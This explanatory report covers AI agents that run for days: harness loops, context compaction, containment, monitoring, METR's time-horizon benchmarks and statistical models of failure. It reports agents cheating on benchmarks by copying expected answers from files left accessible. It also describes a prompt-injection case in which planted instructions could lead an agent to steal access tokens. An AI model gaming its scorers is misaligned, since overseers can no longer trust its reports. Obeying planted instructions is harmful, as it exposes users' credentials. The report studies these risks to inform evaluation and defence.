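# AI agents that work for days or weeks: reliability, containment and oversight

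## What it means for an agent to run for a week

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results until it stops or someone stops it. The tools can be a command line, a web browser, a company's database, or nearly anything else that software can operate. At first, people gave agents jobs that took a few minutes and watched them work. Some agents now work for days with little human attention, mostly on software and research, and developers are preparing for runs of weeks. Whether it is wise to leave an agent alone for that long depends on how often its work is correct, what it can access when something goes wrong, and how soon a person finds out.

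### The loop and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program called the harness, which gives it context, executes its tool calls, stores its notes and restarts it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may read and write, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

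The model in this set-up retains nothing from one call to the next. An agent seems to remember the past hour because the harness resends the transcript at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). After 200 steps the prompt is 200,000 tokens long, and the harness has sent a total of 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million tokens. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, as Bolin acknowledges. Codex saves most of the computation by reusing its earlier work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, which is why the harness adds new text at the end when it can.

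### When the transcript no longer fits

Every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can take into account at once, and its own output counts towards the limit. An agent that works for days will reach it many times. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the transcript with a summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how this works in its coding agent, Claude Code. The model writes the summary itself, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping repetitive tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can omit a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

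Compaction can also make a run harder to inspect. Early versions of Codex summarized the conversation in plain words. The newer method that Bolin describes adds an encrypted item, which preserves context from the earlier conversation for the model but can't be read by a person looking at the transcript.

A harsher alternative to compaction is a full reset, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic has used resets where compaction was not enough. The fresh agent starts with a clean context but has only the handoff to work from.

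Long runs therefore depend heavily on files outside the context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares a long run to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) recommends an instruction file with the goal and the rules, and a progress file that lists finished tasks, known limitations and failed approaches. Later sessions will retry the failed approaches if they aren't recorded.

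Some systems also keep a complete log of events. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps this log outside both the harness and the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent's code runs. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. The model's context window contains only what the harness selects from the log.

Several agents can also share a job. A lead agent divides the work and starts sub-agents that run in parallel, each with its own context window. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Agents can also take different roles, with one planning, another building and another testing, and pass work to each other through files.

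### Five days of one job

The following job is invented, but its parts come from set-ups that Mishra-Sharma, Anthropic and the software engineer Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, describe.

A company wants to move its billing program from an old database to a new one. On Monday at 09:00 an engineer writes an instruction file with the goal, the condition for success (all 2,000 existing tests pass on the new database) and two rules: never delete a test, and save the work to version control after every module. She starts the agent on a rented server. The agent reads the code, lists 60 modules in a progress file and begins with the easiest. At 10:30 the engineer tells it to leave the invoice module's odd rounding alone because the tax office requires it. By 14:00 the transcript has nearly filled the context window, and the harness compacts it into a summary. The summary keeps the finished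 modules and two open bugs but omits dozens of file listings. It also omits the remark about rounding, which had no bearing on the modules then in progress, though the remark is still in the log.

On Tuesday the lead agent starts four sub-agents, each with its own copy of the code. One works on the refunds module for five hours, making about 400 tool calls. It tries a conversion method that proves far too slow, switches to another, and returns a page of text. The lead agent notes the failed method in the progress file and merges the four copies. The other details of those five hours never enter the lead agent's context window.

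The server ends every job after 48 hours, so on Wednesday at 09:00 the process stops while the agent is in the middle of a module. A new process starts on another server. The harness loads the instruction file, the progress file, the latest summary and the events since then, and the agent continues. Forty minutes of unsaved edits were lost with the old server, so the agent makes them again. This is still the same run, because a run lasts from the first instruction to the end, however many processes and servers it uses.

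At 18:00 that day the agent requests a change to a test database that other teams share. The harness holds the request until a person approves it. The engineer has gone home, so she doesn't approve it until 09:00 on Thursday. At 11:00 the agent reaches the invoice module and replaces the unusual rounding with standard rounding. The tests still pass because none of them covers that case.

On Friday at 13:00 the model returns a message that the job is complete. An evaluator agent runs the tests and two fail, so the harness feeds the failures back into the loop. At 16:00 all the tests pass. The engineer receives a two-page report and 140 sets of changes. She reads the report and about 30 of the sets. The following Tuesday at 11:00 a customer calls about an invoice that is off by one cent.

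The engineer typed her remark into the conversation, which felt the same as putting it in the instruction file. If she had put it in the file, the agent would probably have left the rounding alone, because the harness supplies that file again after every compaction and restart.

### Run time, human time and steps

There are three sensible ways to measure how long that job was. Its run time, measured by the clock, was 103 hours, or 88 without the night of waiting for approval. Its human time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the same work, might be three working weeks, or 120 hours. Its steps are the tool calls in the log, say 6,000. For agents these three measures can be completely unrelated, though people often treat them as one quantity because they roughly rise and fall together for a human worker.

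An agent can take much more or much less time than a person on the same task. If a nightly report shows the wrong totals, a programmer who works on the system might suspect a time-zone error, then find and fix it in four hours. An agent might work through 45 possible causes one after another, with a 50-minute test run for each. The test runs take 37.5 hours, and the edits between them bring the total to 40. But if a company needs a program to read an old, badly documented file format, a person might spend a 40-hour week on it. An agent could write most of the code in a few long passes, correct it against sample files and finish in an afternoon.

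| Invented job | Run time | Human time | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the billing program | 103 hours | 120 hours | 6,000 |
| Finding the time-zone error | 40 hours | 4 hours | 300 |
| Reading the old file format | 4 hours | 40 hours | 400 |

The confusion does most harm in discussions of the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR (2026) warns that this is not the length of time for which an agent can work independently. An agent with a time horizon of ten hours might finish a task that takes a human ten hours in one hour, or go wrong in the first ten minutes.

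Human time is also ambiguous, because it depends on who does the task and what counts as one task. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are closer to the work of a new hire or freelancer than to that of someone who already knows the project. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 workers could share the problems. In a properly long task, the later parts make sense only in light of the earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system where every fix exposes a new fault. For tasks that take months, it becomes unclear whether the imagined human has a manager to ask. METR leaves that question open because none of its tasks involve conversation with a person.

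Steps are the least standard of the three. A single tool call may list a folder or launch a script that rewrites 400 files, so step counts from different harnesses are hard to compare. Parallel work also makes run time harder to interpret, because four sub-agents can do twenty hours of agent work in five hours.

Osmani notes that people also call an assistant "long-running" if it keeps an identity and accumulates memory across many tasks. Such an assistant may be in service for a year without ever doing a job that takes more than ten minutes.

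### Reliability, containment, monitoring and oversight

Reliability is the probability that an agent does a job correctly, either on one attempt or on every one of several attempts. If *p* is the chance that an agent completes a given task on a single attempt, its one-attempt reliability over a set of tasks is the average of *p*. Its reliability over *k* independent attempts is the average of *p*ᵏ. Two agents with the same one-attempt reliability can differ greatly over repeated attempts. Suppose one agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the other half, while another has an even chance on every task. Both score 50% on one attempt. Over six attempts, the first agent succeeds every time on 50% of the tasks, and the second on 1.6% of them (0.5 to the sixth power). A company that learns which tasks the first agent can do can safely give it those, but there are no tasks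 that the second agent completes consistently.

The reliability an agent needs depends on the job and on how easily someone can check the result. METR says some tasks where errors are serious and hard to spot need 98% reliability or higher. Measuring reliability across several attempts at a week-long job takes a lot of agent time, since six attempts add up to six weeks.

Containment means limits on what an agent can reach or change that hold whatever the agent tries to do. Withholding the password to a production database is containment, but writing "do not touch the production database" in an instruction file is not, because it works only if the model follows it. In an early design of Anthropic's hosted service, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the access tokens for outside services. To steal the tokens, an attacker only had to plant instructions in text the agent would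 read and get the model to look around its own environment. Anthropic then moved the tokens out of the sandbox. A separate program now fetches them from a vault and calls the services on the agent's behalf, so the agent never handles them. This prevents that theft, but the agent can still misuse any service the program will call for it. Containment can also cover less than it appears to. The sandbox in Codex covers only the built-in command-line tool, and Bolin notes that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

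Monitoring means judging the record of an agent's actions, during the run or after it. A person, a simple program or another model can do this. Trajectory monitoring evaluates the whole sequence of actions rather than one action at a time, as ordinary checks do. In the billing job, the change to the rounding code looks like routine cleanup, and only a monitor that compared Thursday's edit with Monday's remark could have flagged it.

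Human oversight means that a responsible person understands what the agent is doing and can approve, correct or stop it in time to make a difference. Monitoring is not oversight if nobody reads the alarms. The engineer in the example had every formal power over the agent, but reading the log of 6,000 tool calls at 20 seconds each would have taken her 33 hours. Osmani calls auditing even 24 hours of autonomous activity "a real human-time problem". The detection delay is the time between an unwanted action and a responsible person learning of it, which was five days for the rounding error.

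A longer run makes all four harder. It has more steps at which something can fail, and more work gets built on an early mistake. If one action in 10,000 would slip through a gap in the containment, and the actions are independent, the chance of a breach is about 4% in a run of 400 actions and 45% in a run of 6,000. The record grows with the run but the time a person has to read it doesn't, so a growing share of the actions goes unread. Errors also have more time to do damage before anyone notices, especially when people check only the finished product. The rounding error was in the code for 29 hours before the engineer had a report to read. In a four-hour run, she would have had the report the same day.

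## Benchmarks of the longest tasks agents can finish

Repeating a week-long job a few hundred times to learn how often an agent gets it right would cost too much. Researchers mostly use benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of tasks that every agent attempts under the same conditions and scoring rule. The best known benchmark for long tasks is METR's, which introduced the time horizon. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to the real world. A score of 60% means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people can picture a job that takes a programmer an afternoon.

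### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort items into categories. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. The set that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks.

METR next times people on the tasks, a procedure that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes and criticizes. METR recruits software engineers and typically collects about four attempts at each task. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times as the task's human time. This gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. (For two attempts of two and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five.) For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get usable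 timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate instead.

Agents then attempt the same tasks without help, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The calculation doesn't include how long the agent takes.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success, *p*, to the human time of the task, *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

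Here *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, and the logarithm on the left is natural. A more capable agent has a larger *α*, while *β* sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the human time divides the odds by e to the power *β*. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that a dozen variations on one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

The horizons follow from the curve. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power *α*/*β*. At 80%, the odds are 4, so the 80% horizon is 2 to the power (*α* − log 4)/*β*, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

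Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours, and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length. Its curve then passes through these points:

| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 49 to 1 | 98% |
| 2.5 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 40 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 160 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

For work that needs 98% reliability, this agent is good enough only on jobs that take a person twelve minutes or less.

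The twelve-minute figure depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape, though, because it lies far from the middle, and a slightly different curve could give a very different figure there. METR did not derive the logistic shape from a theory of how agents fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, calls it "a convenient functional form". An exponential curve fitted to the same problems gave a similar ranking of the models and similar horizons. The ranking of agents is therefore more certain than any particular number of hours, especially at high reliability.

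### From four minutes to the top of the scale

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes. The horizons of later models grew so quickly that METR began to run short of hard tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new suite, and most of the new values fell within the uncertainty of the old ones.

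Even with the extra tasks, estimates for new models soon became imprecise. By April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so one more success or failure changes the measured success rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

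Roughly 15% of the tasks in METR's suite are public, so a model could have seen them in training. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that removing these tasks barely changes most models' 50% horizons but lowers Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. The drop comes from the model's high scores on one group of public tasks, RE-Bench, which METR thinks it earned legitimately. The drop therefore isn't evidence that the model had memorized answers, but it does mean that a different, equally reasonable selection of tasks would have produced a much lower horizon estimate.

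Mythos Preview was the last model on the original plot. "AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it", from *Faster, Please!*, describes a weekend of online excitement about the result, despite METR's caution that measurements at that level are noisy. The top of the interval around that result is more than six times the bottom, which is too wide to settle whether an agent is ready for a job that takes a person a week.

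### Runs in which the agent cheats

An agent can also pass a task without doing it. A capable agent may exploit a gap in the scoring program, for example by copying the expected answer from a file that the designers left accessible. METR then has to decide how to count the run. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how cheating was scored.

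The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, but a few runs are enough to produce a large gap. For example, an agent might make eight attempts at 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in three, failing honestly in two and cheating in three. If METR counts the cheating as failure, the success rate is 3 out of 8, or 38%. If it discards those runs, the rate is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and if it counts them as successes, the rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, these rates correspond to horizons of about 10, 24 and 48 hours. If the odds fell more slowly, the horizons would be further apart.

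The lowest figure is the best guide for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, because a cheated run delivers work that looks finished and isn't, which can be worse than an ordinary failure. Excluding cheated runs assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on its other attempts. That is doubtful if agents cheat more often when they can't solve a task honestly. The highest figure estimates how long a task can be before the agent stops getting past the scorer, which should alarm a company that relies on automatic tests.

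The two larger figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 71 and 270 hours, also lie well outside the data. The longest tasks in the suite take a person about 30 hours, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so METR got both figures by extending the curve beyond the tasks it tested.

### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgment

METR needed longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results from TH2, a new suite with tasks far longer than those in the original. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Besides the longer tasks, METR included work that is more open-ended.

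Agents' time horizons have continued to grow exponentially on tasks that a program can check. The reported doubling time for the new results is 3.6 months, which would make horizons ten times longer in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, which would make them eight times longer in a year.

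The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one test, they scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. In another, METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, while other accounts of the same post describe some as borderline useful. Both may be true, since a design can come close to being useful without METR wanting to run it, and under either account no design was clearly useful.

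The way developers train models may explain why they fall short on open-ended tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. This works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the result within seconds. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often writes about the limits of AI evaluation, told *MIT Technology Review* that the models' shortcomings on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

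A single time horizon can't describe an agent that can finish a very long programming task but can't design an evaluation worth running. Long jobs also tend to mix checkable work with work that takes judgment. In the invented billing job, a program could check the converted modules but couldn't decide whether to keep the odd rounding. An agent's horizon for checkable tasks therefore probably overstates how long a job it can finish, even when the job has an excellent test suite.

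### Whether a longer task is a harder task

To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line, by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item-response theory, a statistical method also used for school exams, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together from the candidates' right and wrong answers. They used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but never fall.

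The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes three. Elsewhere the spline is close to a straight line. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are a factor of ten on METR's plot.

To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian held back whole families of tasks and predicted the results on them. They compared their two spline models with a straight-line version METR had tried, which beat METR's headline method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Both spline models beat the straight-line version on all 12. Most of the improvement was in predictions for AI models from the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the straight-line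 and spline curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's plot.

The criticism therefore barely changes the horizons of current agents. It matters more for the ones METR will publish next, because nobody knows whether the line relating difficulty to human time stays straight at 100 or 300 hours. If tasks that take a human a month are no harder than tasks that take a week, a slightly better model could move from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon, and the plot would show a very large gain. If difficulty instead rises steeply with task length, real progress would look like a stall. A straight-line fit would not reveal either pattern. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing a plot of estimated difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, which would make a bend visible.

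In some domains, the time a task takes a human is only weakly related to its difficulty for AI, whatever the task's length. METR found a low correlation on tasks that involve understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success over a broad range of economically relevant work. Human time is a strong predictor overall on METR's software tasks, so these horizons are a better planning guide for a software company than for an insurance office.

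### Uncertain human times

Even where human time is the right thing to measure, the measurements are rough. Timed tasks have only four human attempts each, some of which fail, and nearly a third of all tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR's method then treats the resulting number as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, calculates how this uncertainty affects the horizons and the doubling time.

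The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more robust than the horizons themselves, because an error that scales every human time equally doesn't change the doubling time. If METR had recorded every human time at half its true value, every horizon would also be halved. A rise from one hour to eight would be measured as a rise from 30 minutes to four hours, which is still three doublings in the same number of months.

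Two more specific corrections would move the horizons in opposite directions. METR averages only the successful attempts, so its human times leave out people who worked for hours and failed. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR expects random errors in human times to inflate the most capable models' 50% horizons. Such errors put some easier tasks among the long ones and some harder tasks among the short ones, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve can fall below 80% too early and reach 50% too late. By one approach, correcting this would cut frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out a cut anywhere from 0% to 60%. If both corrections were right, they would roughly cancel by coincidence.

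METR may have timed better engineers on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. Recent models, whose horizons depend on the long tasks, would then be better than they appear, and true growth would be faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

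The new suite makes this problem worse. Having four people attempt a 100-hour task would take 400 hours of skilled work, and some of them would fail or give up. METR will have to rely more on estimates as its tasks get longer, and the longer tasks matter most for week-long runs.

### The choice of tasks

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects that the people METR timed were a small, biased sample of its peers. His main objection, and the one most relevant to unsupervised work, is that the tasks are unrealistic.

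METR has listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring, which favours tasks with fixed answer formats and little need for value judgments. None of its tasks involve cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require an agent to conserve a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly argues that when a program has to decide whether an agent succeeded, benchmark designers will tend to pick clear-cut tasks.

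Witkin goes too far in saying the benchmark reveals almost nothing. The time a human needs for a task does predict agents' success on METR's tasks, and a model that can finish a 16-hour programming task in any setting can do something GPT-4 could not. But he is right that the benchmark's omissions all favour the agent. The omitted conditions are also much like those an agent would face in a week of unattended work: other people and agents change the same system, money and computing time are limited, and a bad command can destroy something that has no backup.

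METR has responded by building different tests. Its November results partly support the critics, since the models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Agents also fall short of their benchmark results when they work inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, well below what a benchmark horizon of 16 hours would suggest.

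The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another measure METR has tried, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a human expert would each achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The measure doesn't depend on whether an agent passes or fails a task.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates to work out that people need roughly 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be random variation. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1% and Claude Opus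 4.8 by about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

METR stresses that the cost of the human work is very uncertain, and a single contest is a narrow basis for a general claim. But the pattern matches METR's earlier tests, in which agents did small jobs quickly and cheaply but fell behind people as the budget and difficulty grew. An agent costs money for as long as it runs, and in a week-long run the later spending may achieve very little.

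### A week alone

A time horizon gives a rough estimate of how often an agent would finish a week-long job, if "week" means 40 hours of human work. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would finish such a job 29% of the time. The ends of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 and 55 hours, would give 18% and 58%. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would give 22%, 64% and 87%. None of these rates is high enough to leave important work unchecked, and Sol's highest rate depends on how METR treats cheating.

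The same curve shows how much agents would have to improve. To finish 40-hour jobs 80% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 160 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, going from 16 hours to 160 would take a year. Finishing them 98% of the time would require a horizon of almost 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, and reaching it would take another year or so at the same rate. These are extrapolations from a curve that may bend, and they are based on tasks that are tidier than most jobs. METR also bases task lengths on how long newcomers take, so a job that takes the company's own engineer a week might count as a two-week task, which the agent would be less likely to finish.

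An agent that fails a task is likely to fail it again, because agents tend to be either able or unable to do a particular task. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if an agent's repeated runs at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. A company with many similar jobs can learn by trial which ones to give to agents, but it can't do this for a one-time job such as a migration.

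The horizon also counts all failures equally. An agent that stops on the first day to ask for help gets the same score as one that works for days and delivers something subtly wrong, or one that deletes customer records along the way. A run can still count as a success when the agent does damage that the scoring program doesn't check for. An agent could also reach a 40-hour horizon entirely on runs that lasted no more than an afternoon, without going through the dozens of compactions and restarts that a week of continuous work might involve.

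## Statistical models of failure over a long run

The estimate that an agent with a 16-hour horizon finishes a 40-hour job 29% of the time depends on the shape of METR's curve, which METR chose for convenience. A theory of how failures build up during a run would give a better reason to trust such estimates. It might also show whether to split up a long job, restart it or check it along the way. The main candidates come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live and machines last.

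### Errors that compound

The simplest theory treats a job as a chain of *n* steps. The agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. Then

success = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. An even chance of getting through 10,000 steps requires an error rate of about 7 per 100,000 steps, and a 99% chance requires a rate of one per million.

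These figures assume that every error is fatal, but agents repair many of their errors. When a command fails, for example, an agent may read the error message and try something else. The *e* in the formula is therefore the rate of unrepaired errors, which may be far lower than the rate of all errors in the agent's log. Because steps vary so much in size, most of the statistical work measures a job by how long it would take a person instead of counting steps.

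### A constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the continuous version of the same idea. The hazard is the chance that a run fails in the next stretch of work, given that it has not failed yet. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested that an agent's hazard is the same for every minute that a human would need for the task. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

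*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same thing as its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This answers a question that time horizons invite, namely why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. If it has an even chance of getting through Monday, it has a one-in-four chance of getting through Monday and Tuesday.

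For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the formula gives a 2 to the power −2.5, or 18%, chance of completing a 40-hour task. The agent has a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour of the task, measured by how long the work would take a human.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other level of reliability. This agent's 80% horizon is about five hours, which is log 0.8 / log 0.5 = 0.32 of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or 14 minutes. To complete 40-hour tasks 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 2,760 hours, well over a year of full-time human work.

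Ord fitted this curve to the success rates that METR published in 2025. It fitted some models better than METR's own curve and others worse. Overall, the two fitted about equally well, though Ord's curve has one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He didn't run a formal statistical comparison. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 is close to the curve's predicted 0.32, given how noisy the estimates were. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

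The people in METR's data did not show a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12, whereas a constant hazard would predict only 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error that makes the gap look smaller than it is.) Perhaps people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard. A similar ambiguity affects the results for agents.

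### A falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on. If *h* is still the 50% horizon, the curve is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*κ*)

The hazard is constant over time when *κ* is 1 and rises when *κ* is above 1, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When *κ* is below 1, the hazard falls, so a run that has lasted a long time is less likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just begun.

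Hamilton found a *κ* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable ones, compared with about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard, but their *κ* was no closer to the human value. He concluded that agents don't get worse by accumulating errors, and that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. He warned that the estimates rest on limited data, especially for the weaker models, many of which fail almost immediately.

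This persuaded Ord, who retracted his earlier hypothesis within two weeks. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he wrote that he was convinced because *κ* was significantly below 1 for every model. The improved fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter will always fit better. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A low, human-like *κ* would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated *κ* was much like that of other models.

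METR's own curve, the log-logistic, also has a falling hazard at the slopes typical of recent models. In the same notation it is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The 29% estimate used a slope *β* of 1. With a slope of 0.8, which is more typical of recent models, it becomes 32%. The three curves compare as follows for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours:

| Curve | Success on a 40-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 50% horizon needed for 99% success at 40 hours |
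|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 18% | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 2,760 hours |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 30% | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 46,000 hours |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.8 | 32% | 2.8 hours | 3 minutes | 12,500 hours |

The curves with a falling hazard predict higher success rates on tasks longer than the agent's horizon and much lower rates on short ones, so they are the pessimistic choice for someone who needs 99% reliability. Because horizons have been growing exponentially, the large differences in the last column correspond to much smaller differences in when agents would reach those figures. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon that starts at 16 hours will reach 2,760 hours in a little over two years, 12,500 in just under three and 46,000 in about three and a half.

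METR's data aren't sufficient to determine which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and log-logistic curves on 14 models, and each fit seven of them better. METR later tested how well a wider range of curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual one, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. The curves nearly coincide around the 50% point, where most of the information is, and diverge where there is very little. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible a priori. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and notes that, in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does.

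Failures on very short tasks also distort estimates for long ones. METR's researcher changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter everywhere, and a flatter curve declines more slowly on long tasks. These failures may also explain some of the apparent fall in the hazard, because an agent that occasionally fails a two-minute task will look like one whose risk of failure drops as it keeps working.

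### Easy tasks mixed with hard ones

A larger problem is that no agent in METR's data does the same task at several lengths. The curve compares success on two-hour tasks with success on different eight-hour tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

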